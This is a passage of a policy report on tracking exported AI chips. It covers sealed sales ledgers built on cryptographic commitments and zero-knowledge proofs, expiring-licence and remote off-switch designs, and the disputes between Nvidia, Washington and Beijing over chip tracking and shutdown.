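**Aggregated publication** hides individual companies in a total, but it fails when one of them dominates. If the ledger's keeper published that companies had sold 100,000 AI chips in a month, and AMD knew that it had sold 8,000, AMD would have a good estimate of Nvidia's sales. Totals also reveal too much where there are few participants. The exercise app Strava published a world map of its users' combined routes in 2017, and analysts soon found the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan,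 where hardly anyone else used the app. National totals for AI chips would be reasonably safe for the United States, but a total for a country with one large data centre would reveal how many chips that data centre had bought.

**Legal secrecy** means punishing people who pass information on. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and the organisation that enforces the convention sorts sensitive material into three grades. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. During an inspection, a company can cover equipment unrelated to the convention.

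These rules have led chemical companies in rival countries to admit inspectors for more than 25 years, but they haven't stopped every leak. In 2020, the organisation found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over its investigation of an attack in Syria. In 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them with hacking equipment beside the organisation's headquarters. Neither case involved a chemical company's trade secrets, so the annex has protected companies' information better than it has protected politically sensitive investigations.

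American export-licence data has similar protection. The law exempts licence applications from freedom-of-information requests, and Huizenga's text would extend the exemption to records collected under the Chip Security Act. Congress can still obtain the data, and a committee can publish it if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. In October 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that, over roughly six months, suppliers had received 113 licences, worth about $61 billion, to sell to the Chinese company Huawei. A foreign buyer might reasonably conclude that Congress would publish details of its purchases if they became a political issue.

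For an export ledger, these measures would probably reduce the harm to honest buyers to a level that other regulated industries accept. The harm is harder to reduce with a treaty ledger, because the reader a government fears most is another member government. Secrecy law can't stop China or the United States from using what it lawfully learns from the ledger.

### Does location add much to what Nvidia already collects?

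Both sides in the debate over the Chip Security Act accept that Nvidia can collect a lot of data about its customers' chips. They disagree about whether a government requirement to collect it would matter.

*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports the bill of the same name. The group, which lobbies for AI safety laws, argues that the bill's location checks would place a chip only to within about 50 miles, while operators already track each chip's temperature and power use. Power use can reveal when a company is training a model. The group also says companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

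Nvidia's descriptions of its Fleet Intelligence software support the first part of that argument. The software sends measurements repeatedly, according to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*. When Nvidia announced the software, it said operators could use it to track power spikes, memory traffic and how busy each chip is. Nvidia has also confirmed to Reuters that the software can show which country a chip is in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

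| | Sales ledger | Location check | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chip | Yes | No | Shows which customer enrolled it |
| Where it is | Only if owners must report it | Roughly | Yes |
| How busy it is | No | No | Yes |
| How much power it uses | No | No | Yes |

The trade associations object mainly to the mandate. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where chips are. But he argued that a government requirement would make foreign customers doubt the privacy of American products, though he called their existing doubts unfounded. He was also alarmed that the version of the bill then before a House committee mentioned "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what customers run on their chips. The Semiconductor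 Industry Association (SIA, 2026) also warned that unproven security features could damage trust in American chips.

Earlier drafts were more cautious about such data. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes one that postponed telemetry and performance throttling until officials had studied them.

The Action Fund has the better argument about the amount of information revealed, because a rough location reveals much less about a company's work than a minute-by-minute record of how hard its chips are running. But customers who choose to install Fleet Intelligence get benefits in return, such as early warning of faults. CBS News reports that some overseas cloud companies have not had that choice since Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026.

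Huizenga's text of June 2026 would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies therefore no longer describes the bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people who spoke to Eastland, that the bill changed little before congressional leaders agreed in early December to add it to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law. If it passes with the record-keeping power intact, Commerce could build the ledger itself, and the trade associations' worry about who holds the data would be harder to dismiss.

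## Can the ledger be checked without being read?

Cryptography partly addresses the fear that competitors, thieves or rival governments would read the ledger. Buyers and sellers could hide the contents of their entries while still letting the governments that keep the ledger confirm that the numbers added up and that nobody had exceeded an agreed limit. Some cryptocurrencies have used the same mathematics for years. Researchers have built a prototype for nuclear warheads, but nobody seems to have built one for AI chips.

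### Sealing an entry

To make a commitment, the owner of some data calculates a short code from it and publishes the code. Other people can't work out the data from the code, and the owner can't later find different data that gives the same code. To open the commitment, the owner reveals the data, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published code.

A plain hash of a chip's serial number makes later changes to the number detectable but doesn't keep it secret. If serial numbers have ten digits, there are ten billion possible numbers. Someone with a computer that tries ten million a second can test them all in about 17 minutes and match every hash in the ledger to a chip. A hashed order size is even easier to guess.

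Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, add a random number to the data before hashing it, so that someone who guesses the serial number correctly still can't confirm the guess. A random number with 256 binary digits has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try. The owner keeps the number secret until it is time to open the entry, and picks a new one for every entry because reusing it would give two orders of the same size the same code.

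### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Another kind of commitment can be combined to give a commitment to the total, which isn't possible with hashes because hashing scrambles the numbers. To commit to *v* chips with a random value *r*, a company calculates g^*v* × h^*r*, where g and h are fixed public numbers. It publishes only the remainder after dividing the result by a very large prime number, which makes the calculation impractical to reverse.

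Suppose a chipmaker declares that it made 1,000 chips. It sold 600 to Ash and 400 to Birch but doesn't want to publish either figure.

| | Sale to Ash | Sale to Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Random value | 7,182 | 2,951 | 10,133 |
| Who knows these numbers | The maker and Ash | The maker and Birch | Everyone |

The maker publishes the values of the two commitments, g^600 × h^7182 and g^400 × h^2951, but not the exponents. Multiplying the commitments adds their exponents, giving g^1000 × h^10133. The maker has already published the totals, 1,000 and 10,133, so anyone can calculate g^1000 × h^10133 and check that it matches the product. An outsider learns nothing about the split, because any other division of the 1,000 chips could have produced the same two commitments with different random values. In practice, the random values, here 7182 and 2951, have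 about 77 digits.

The maker also sends Ash its two numbers privately. Ash checks that they open the commitment and that 600 chips arrived, then signs. The maker can't later claim that the commitment was to 500 chips unless it knows which power of g equals h. The ledger's designers must therefore choose g and h so that nobody knows that power, for example by calculating both from a published sentence.

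Checking the sum alone doesn't prevent fraud. A dishonest maker could produce 1,200 chips, sell them all to Ash and add a commitment to minus 200 chips for an invented buyer. The hidden numbers would still add up to 1,000. The maker also needs to prove that neither number is negative, without revealing either.

### Proving that an entry obeys the rules

A zero-knowledge proof can let someone check the ledger without reading it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes such a proof as an exchange that reveals nothing except that a statement is true.

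Suppose Ash has published h^7 and wants to prove that it knows the exponent, 7. (A real exponent would be far too long to guess.) Ash picks another secret number, say 20, and publishes h^20. The inspector sends back a random number, say 3, and Ash answers with 20 + 3 × 7 = 41. The inspector then checks that h^41 equals h^20 × (h^7)^3. The answer doesn't reveal the 7, because 11 + 3 × 10 and 5 + 3 × 12 also make 41. Someone who didn't know the exponent could prepare for one of the inspector's possible numbers, but the inspector has an enormous number to choose from. Ash can also take the inspector's number from a hash of its first message, which lets it attach a finished proof to a ledger entry with no inspector present.

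To show that 600 isn't negative, the maker writes it in binary, as 1001011000, and commits to each of the ten digits. It proves that each digit is either 0 or 1 without showing which. Anyone can then combine the ten commitments, weighting each by its place value, and check that they match the original commitment to 600. Ten binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 1,023, so a maker that had committed to minus 200 couldn't produce the proof.

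A limit on holdings works the same way. The keepers combine the commitments for everything Ash has received and passed on, which gives them a commitment to its balance. If the limit is 10,000 chips and Ash has 6,000, Ash proves that the limit minus its balance isn't negative. But the proof covers only one account, so an owner with five shell companies could stay under the limit in each. Somebody would still have to check who was behind the accounts.

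Proofs can also show that no chip has two owners. Each sale cancels the seller's sealed entry and creates a new one for the buyer. The seller publishes a tag calculated from the old entry and a secret key, along with a proof that the tag is correct. Nobody else can tell which entry the tag cancels, but if the seller tries to sell the same chip again, the same tag appears and the keepers reject the sale. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses a similar method to stop people from spending hidden coins twice.

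### Opening a few entries

An inspector sometimes needs to read an entry. If the owner commits to each field separately, it can reveal only the fields the inspector asks for, such as a chip's serial number and country but not its price. The owner also supplies the random values for those fields and the few hashes that link them to the published record, as in the append-only log described earlier.

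The owner must not choose which entries to open. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests a fair way to choose what to check when a country wants to prove it is limiting its deployed missiles. The country makes a cryptographically protected declaration about its silos, a public source of random numbers selects some of them, and satellites help outsiders check that those silos are empty. The same kind of random source could select serial numbers from a chip ledger, and inspectors could then go to find those chips.

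*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) notes that opening a very small share of the entries can provide assurance about all the others. The statistics are the same as for physical inspections. An owner who claims to have lost the random values for a selected entry would have to be counted as failing the test, because otherwise dishonest owners could make the same claim to avoid opening entries that would expose them.

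### Sealed declarations of nuclear sites

Arms-control researchers have studied this problem for decades. In 1990, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed using cryptographic commitments to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) explored using such commitments to get reluctant states to declare their warheads early.

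Philippe and colleagues worked out a fuller design in 2019, using North Korea as the example. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a set of targets if talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the entire list at the start with a single hash, short enough to write on a piece of paper, and then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks progressed.

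The design can also expose an undeclared site. North Korea seals an entry for each of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, on a grid covering the country. Most entries record no site, since experts expect only 100 to 200 sites. If American intelligence suspects a particular place, North Korea must show whether it declared a site there. If it didn't, inspectors visit. Each sealed entry also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that North Korea didn't prepare the entry before receiving the number.

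A chip ledger could use serial numbers instead of points on a map. If a rack turned up in Shanghai, officials could request the entry for its serial number. They would learn who last owned the rack or that nobody had registered it, without seeing any other entry. The simple version of this design would be unwieldy with ten billion possible serial numbers, but cryptographers have more compact designs.

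### A passport for each warhead

The "Warhead Passport" is the closest thing to a working sealed ledger of individual objects. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes how the United States and Russia could use it to track each other's nuclear warheads. Whenever one country moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other a cryptographic commitment to the details and a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. The proof might show that the warhead went to a permitted site and that the journey took a reasonable time.

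At agreed intervals, each country can ask the other to open parts of some entries. Until then, the recipient can't tell which entries concern the same warhead or how many warheads there are. If a country can't prove that it followed the rules, for example because a blizzard delayed a train, it marks the entry as an exception and explains why. The system uses an American hash function and a Russian one together, so neither country has to trust the other's choice.

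The project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. On a rented server, creating a proof took about 33 minutes, plus more than four minutes of preparation. Checking it took about 23 milliseconds. Each proof was 384 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. Perry and Zhukov estimated that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would need only 22.3 gigabytes of storage.

That is about 110 million updates, slightly more than the 100 million that ten million AI chips would generate at ten events each. At 37 minutes per proof and a dollar an hour for the server, ten proofs would cost about $6 per chip. This is a rough estimate because a chip ledger would have different rules, but $6 is very little compared with the $40,000 price of a chip. A hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs could cut the cost a lot. For one common task, it needs over 200 times fewer computing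 steps than the American standard, though governments might prefer the standards they already know.

To set up the system, the two countries must generate shared parameters, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to make them could forge proofs. If each country contributes its own secret and destroys it, neither has to trust the other.

Software mistakes are a bigger worry. In 2018, an engineer working on Zcash found a flaw that would have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins without anyone noticing. The developers fixed it and found no evidence that anyone had used it, but counterfeiting was hard to rule out because balances were hidden. A similar flaw in a chip ledger could let someone record chips that don't exist or hide ones that do, while every proof appeared valid.

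### How ready is this for AI agreements?

Recent studies of AI agreements mostly consider the harder problem of proving what chips have computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Shavit's view that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for checking large training runs. He suggested running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust. A chip sale involves only a few numbers, so these doubts about checking training runs don't apply to a sales ledger.

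Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They want states to build a neutral data centre where each side can test the other's sealed data without reading it. For sites whose chips lack suitable security features, they propose special network equipment that makes commitments to all traffic. They say its cost and installation time are still unclear.

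*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart likewise thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

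The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for checks that rely on special hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, which are hard-to-falsify records. A sealed sales ledger would fit that description.

A government could probably build a prototype of such a ledger fairly soon, given the results for warheads. The ledger would still need a reliable way to connect each entry to a physical chip, since a skilled attacker might extract the secret keys from today's chips. Harack and colleagues mention that inspectors who update a register in person could instead identify the hardware by covering part of it in glitter glue and photographing the pattern.

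### What sealing can't fix

A valid proof about false data reveals nothing about the actual chips. Birch and Cedar could seal their false sale of 600 chips, prove that the number was positive and balance both accounts. The Warhead Passport has the same weakness, but Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have good reason to keep their warhead records accurate, since a mistake could mean losing track of a weapon. A shell company that plans to close next month has no similar reason to keep accurate chip records.

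Sealing the ledger also keeps out people who might catch the lie. Bloomberg pieced together Megaspeed's imports from customs records it could read. Reporters couldn't compare a sealed ledger with other documents, so officials with permission to open entries would have to do it.

Totals still reveal information when there are few buyers. Ash can subtract its own 600 chips from the published 1,000, much as AMD could estimate Nvidia's sales from a monthly total. If Ash knows that Birch was the only other customer, it learns that Birch bought 400, which the commitment was supposed to hide. The ledger could publish totals only for large groups of sales, but that would make it harder for auditors to trace a discrepancy to one maker.

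The timing of entries can also help identify buyers. If the ledger gains 50,000 sealed entries in a week and lorries are arriving at Larch's new data centre, a rival can guess who bought the chips. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that satellite observations could help someone link warhead entries in this way. A chip ledger could publish entries in batches of a fixed size and pad each batch with sealed entries for zero chips, which look the same as real ones. This would have few drawbacks, although investigators would have to wait for the next batch.

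Inspectors who visit a data centre to find a few chips can see enough of its layout, equipment and connections to estimate how many chips are there, which may be the number the owner sealed. Harack and colleagues don't expect inspectors to learn many secrets just by looking, because they would mostly see what they had come to check. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also let auditors review logs of how much computing the chips had done and who had entered the building. Under that plan, sealing the ledger would protect Larch from its competitors but not from a careless or dishonest auditor.

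Someone also has to keep the keys safe for as long as the entries matter. In the Warhead Passport, each country uses one long-term secret key to generate the random values for all its entries. A spy who stole the key could work out those values, then guess the contents of each entry and confirm the guesses. If the country lost the key and had no other copy of the random values, it couldn't open its own entries. A chip owner would face the same risks with fewer people to guard the key.

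For export enforcement, owners can't be the only ones who hold keys. If a shell company closed and its key was lost, investigators couldn't read the record of the sale they needed to see. BIS would want a copy of every key, or at least the power to recover one. Designers could split each recovery key among several bodies so that no single official could use it, or make each recovery take days of computing so that nobody could open the whole ledger at once. A foreign buyer would still have to accept that the US government could read its purchases when it chose to.

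Under a treaty, China would be unlikely to give the United States its keys, so each government would hold its own. The main danger would then be that a government refuses to open an entry. The treaty could define a refusal as a violation, but the other governments would have to decide how to respond without knowing what the entry contained.

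## Does recording chips lead to switching them off remotely?

A ledger can't switch off a chip, because it is only a list, and removing a chip from it doesn't affect the hardware. Critics worry that once a government knows who owns every chip, it may want the power to stop some of them from working. Several published proposals would provide that power, and some chips already in data centres may need only new software to support it.

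### Records, location checks and off switches

Tracking and disabling need different parts and give officials different powers.

| | What the chip needs | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sales ledger | A serial number or, better, an identity key | See who owns the chip |
| Location check | An identity key and software that signs replies quickly | See roughly where the chip is |
| Expiring licence | A usage meter, a way to halt the chip and memory the owner can't alter | Stop the chip later by not renewing its licence |
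| Remote shut-off command | A way to halt the chip and a connection to carry the command | Stop the chip at once |

A chip that shuts down only on command keeps running when it is disconnected, so a smuggler could defeat the system by unplugging a network cable, whereas a chip with an expiring licence stops unless somebody renews it. James Petrie, who has published two designs for disabling AI chips, chose expiry for this reason. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), he points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

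### What tracking and disabling share

Tracking chips and disabling them both depend on telling one chip from another. The secret key that proves a chip's identity to an inspector can also sign the chip's replies to a location check, and a licensing system can use the same identity to ensure that each licence works on only one chip. But an identity key alone can't disable a chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, for example, uses certificates stored on each chip to confirm that the chip is genuine, and Nvidia describes the program that collects the data as read-only.

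A ledger would be most useful for disabling particular chips. A regulator has to know which chips a smuggler holds before it can refuse the smuggler licences, but it needs no list to stop every chip in the world. The ledger would therefore help a government stop one customer's chips while leaving everyone else's running, which is the kind of disabling that foreign buyers have most reason to fear.

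Licensing could also create a ledger where none existed. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests that owners apply for licences by sending the regulator a list of their chips' identity numbers. The regulator could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. Anyone who objects to a ledger on privacy grounds has at least as much reason to object to expiring licences.

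The technical step from tracking to disabling may be small. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 already has the most important security features a licensing system needs. It checks that its firmware comes from an approved source, it can block a return to older versions, and it has some memory that an owner can't easily change. He estimated that a company could build a basic version of the system in three months and a sturdier one in six, then install it on chips it had already sold. These estimates are rough because he couldn't see the H100's internal design.

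Nvidia has restricted its own products before. In 2021, it limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler, because the chip wouldn't have to recognise what kind of work it was doing. But such restrictions can easily fail. Within weeks of launching the first restricted card, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the mining limit.

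Protection against older firmware would stop an owner who installed firmware with a licence check from going back to the old version. The owner could refuse the update, but Petrie suggests that governments could make it compulsory or require it for easier export approval. A manufacturer could also make it a condition of the warranty. A customer who buys a chip with no off switch therefore can't be sure it will never get one. The hardware may already be suitable, so the main barriers are law, commercial pressure and the owner's willingness to refuse.

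### Proposals that combine them

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine tracking and disabling in their Compute Pause Button. They say their supply registry wouldn't control exports by itself, but they consider tracking, technical limits and legal rules all necessary, like the legs of a tripod. Under their plan, an authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence after the chip moved to a prohibited country or a barred organisation obtained it. As a commercial precedent, they mention Intel's "On Demand" scheme, which activates extra features on some server processors after the sale.

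*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips could automatically switch off or limit what they do if moved to an unauthorised area. This is meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and the proposal accepts that the security wouldn't be perfect. But errors would matter more than in a system that only tracks chips. A slow reply to an ordinary location check leads at most to an inspection, but if the chip acts on the result by itself, the owner may lose the use of a server before anyone investigates.

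Other proposals separate recording chips from switching them off remotely. The registers designed by CNAS, Cheng and OHGOOD wouldn't disable chips that offenders already had. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies track chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the version introduced in 2025 left room for remote kill switches.

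A government can thus adopt a ledger without adopting a remote off switch. But the fear that one will lead to the other has some basis, because some supporters of a global ledger have said openly that they want both.

### How an expiring licence works

In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence is a small file that names one chip and allows it to run for a set number of clock cycles. Each cycle is one tick of the internal clock that keeps the chip's circuits in step. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, so it lasts about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

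The chip handles each licence in four steps:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for an unused licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names the right chip, has a higher number than any licence it has already used, and carries the regulator's valid signature.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

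The chip doesn't need an internet connection. An owner with an isolated data centre could send the regulator a list of chips by email and carry the licences in on a storage device. Petrie suggests that manufacturers distribute the licences but don't decide who gets them, because a manufacturer worried about bad publicity might approve a customer it should refuse.

The hardest part is stopping an owner from using the same licence twice. Ordinary memory can't prevent this, because the owner could copy it before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards. The chip could instead burn a fuse for each licence, but Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses and a five-year working life, a chip could use one licence every 18 days on average. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it powers down, so every restart would use another fuse. Longer licences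 would save fuses but let a smuggled chip run for longer after the regulator stopped issuing new licences.

An owner who expected the regulator to withhold licences could save them up in advance. To prevent this, the regulator could send each chip new licences only after receiving a signed report from it showing that it had used its old ones. Someone with a laboratory might still tamper with the meter or the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie accepts this weakness but argues that tampering would be slow, expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

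### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to make that kind of tampering impractical. It would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. An attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the body that authorises the chips. If that body approves, it signs the number and returns it. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which it counts down as it works. A block needs at most about 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Ten thousand blocks would use at most about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

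The blocks store only the public key used to check signatures, so the chip holds no secret to steal. But a random number doesn't show which chip produced it. A smuggler could ask an approved company to submit the smuggled chips' numbers as if they came from its own chips. To detect this, officials would need to know how many chips the company owned, which is the sort of information a ledger would provide.

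This design needs new chips, which take years to develop, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Petrie also acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may dislike sending out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers, because someone could hide stolen data in them.

He suggests that later versions could permit only approved models or types of work. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a more ambitious idea, called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitored the chip. FlexHEG would take several years of research. Either idea would give the authority much more control than an off switch, by letting it decide what customers were allowed to compute.

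### Buterin's weekly signatures

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes an off switch that can't single anyone out. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, he favours making people legally liable for harm caused by AI and offers the off switch in case liability isn't enough. His goal is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years, to give people time to prepare if AI systems seem close to causing a catastrophe.

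Each industrial AI machine would include a small trusted chip that checked every week for signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military links. If any of the three didn't sign, the machines would stop.

Every machine would use the same signatures. Once the three bodies published them, anybody could copy them, so there would be no practical way to keep one machine running without allowing all the others to run. The machines could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, which would stop the three bodies from secretly giving signatures to a favoured company or army while everyone else's machines shut down. Buterin mentions registering hardware and verifying its location as other ways to enforce a pause.

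He would exclude consumer hardware because he doesn't want kill switches in people's laptops or harsh measures forced on small countries. A 90 to 99 per cent reduction doesn't require controlling every computer. He also thinks people would resist extending the scheme to home computers because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance. That is plausible for a laptop taken on holiday, but many consumer devices are online all day, and their owners might not notice the weekly signature.

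Going by Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, a 99 per cent cut would still leave the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, more than four times as many as Larch bought in the earlier example. The remaining chips would have many different owners, which would make them harder to use together, but a government could try to gather them.

It would also be years before a switch could achieve such a cut. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, the older chips would still provide 10 per cent of the total after almost three years, and 1 per cent after five and a half. Firmware updates for existing chips could speed this up, but only where owners installed them.

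Buterin admits the scheme has holes and calls it a stopgap. He expects anything a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop about five years later. So the scheme could provide at most a few years of delay, and it would have to be in place before the emergency began.

### What if someone steals the keys?

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who stole the key used to sign shut-off commands could stop every chip that accepted them, in every country, within minutes.

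With expiring licences, the same theft would instead let the thief issue unlimited licences and keep smuggled chips running. To stop chips, an attacker would have to prevent renewals, for example by destroying the keys or cutting the network. Petrie warns that losing every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. However, each backup is another copy that thieves could target.

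Petrie and Buterin would both divide the power to sign licences among several bodies. This protects against the theft of a single signing key, but the more signatures a licence needs, the fewer bodies have to refuse to sign for the chips to stop working.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal to issue licences | Bodies that must refuse to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
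| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose each of three bodies has a 1 per cent chance a year of being unable to sign when it should, and their failures are independent. If all three must sign, the chance of an accidental shutdown is about 3 per cent a year. If two are enough, it is about 0.03 per cent. Buterin's rule is good at preventing secret exceptions, but a fire, a cyberattack or a staff strike at just one of the three bodies could cause a shutdown.

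NVIDIA compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with spare keys for officials. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the government's access and still use the encryption. The comparison is a useful warning that official designs can have serious flaws. But Clipper was meant to let the government read private messages, whereas an off switch reveals nothing about a customer's work.

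### Mistakes

Chips could also stop working without an attack. In December 2018, about 32 million customers of the British mobile network O2 lost data services because a certificate had expired in software made by Ericsson. An agency issuing licences for millions of chips could make a similar mistake, or lose its funding when licences were due for renewal.

Expiry gives people some time to notice a problem. If a company has a month's licences left when the agency's computers fail, the agency has a month to repair them before the company's chips stop. But a smuggler with a month's licences left can also keep using its chips for that month after the agency cancels them. No licence length both leaves plenty of time for repairs and stops smugglers quickly, and a month might be too long to wait when people are trying to stop a dangerous training run.

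In Petrie's 2025 design, every allowance returns to zero when a chip turns off, so after a power cut the operator must get new approval before restarting. Petrie suggests licences lasting several days to cover network failures, but these wouldn't help a data centre that had lost power as well. It would need a satellite link or hand-delivered approvals, which he also suggests. Faulty security blocks could also stop honest owners from using their chips. Petrie says chip designers can reduce that risk by testing the blocks as they test other circuits, but they can't easily repair a fault in the silicon after selling the chip.

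### Hospitals and power grids

NVIDIA says its processors are inside medical scanners, air-traffic radar and systems that manage city traffic. Switching off the wrong ones could kill people. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

Limiting the switch to data-centre AI chips would protect most of that equipment, but not a hospital that sends its scans to an AI model in a data centre or an electricity company that uses one to predict demand. The same H100 might process scans in the morning and help train a model at night.

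A regulator could keep renewing licences for essential services. But it would need a list of exempt chips and a way to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Armies and well-connected companies would also ask for exemptions, which Buterin designed his scheme to prevent. His scheme doesn't distinguish a hospital's machines from an AI company's, so a shutdown would stop both.

Hospitals could prepare by keeping some older chips or being ready to work without AI for a year or two. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention severely slowing chips, instead of stopping them, when their allowance runs out. That might let a hospital process its urgent scans, but nobody knows how many essential services could manage with chips running at a tenth of their normal speed. The risk to essential services seems the hardest objection to answer for a switch meant to stop most of the world's computing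 power.

### Using the switch in a dispute

A government that controlled licences could use them to pressure other countries. In a trade dispute with an ally, for example, the United States could threaten a shutdown without announcing one, by delaying the renewal of the ally's licences. The ally might give in before any chip stopped working, so there might be no public sign that the United States had used its power.

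Buterin answers that a government that blocked the weekly signatures would shut down its own data centres along with everyone else's. The United States would lose more computing power than any other country. A threat to block the signatures would be much more credible from a country whose chips were outside the scheme. If China could block one of the three signatures while Huawei's chips had no switch, it could stop its competitors' machines and keep its own running. The scheme therefore needs every major chipmaker to take part.

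Companies are also less likely to buy chips that a foreign government might switch off. This objection has already affected Nvidia, although the company says its chips have no kill switch.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over security risks in the H20, its slower chip for the Chinese market. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that the technologies for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely had "matured". It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents.

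Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening, telling a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The following week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the post comparing a kill switch to a car dealer's control over a parking brake. It appeared in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber was answering Beijing and also urging Washington not to require such features.

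The regulator's statement, as Xinhua reported it, named no experts and gave no technical evidence. It also conflated the claim that a technology is ready to use with the claim that a particular chip contains it. Nvidia's denial isn't independent evidence either, since the company had billions of dollars of H20 sales at stake. Both sides could be partly right. If Petrie's reading of the H100's documents is correct, a chip in the same family could have no off switch today but still be able to receive one in an update.

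Geopolitechs says the regulator acted mainly because American politicians were proposing location checks. If so, a proposal to track chips was enough to make China ask about remote shutdown. Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. Fear of a backdoor may not have been the only reason, since Geopolitechs also reports that Chinese opinion of the chip had soured after senior American officials publicly called it outdated.

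Nvidia repeated its denial when it introduced Fleet Intelligence later that year. In a statement to Reuters quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, it said that no feature in its chips lets Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely. Customers can't check this from the software's public code because that code doesn't show the chip's firmware, where Petrie's first design would put an off switch.

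Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence can only monitor chips, not disable them. But customers who worry about what might come next can point to Nvidia's recent decision, under pressure from Washington, to make it compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

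## How far has the United States gone towards tracking chips?

By early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring checks on AI chips after export, but no law made owners report every sale. The Chip Security Act would require the checks. According to Eastland, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it.

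### From location checks to a list of options

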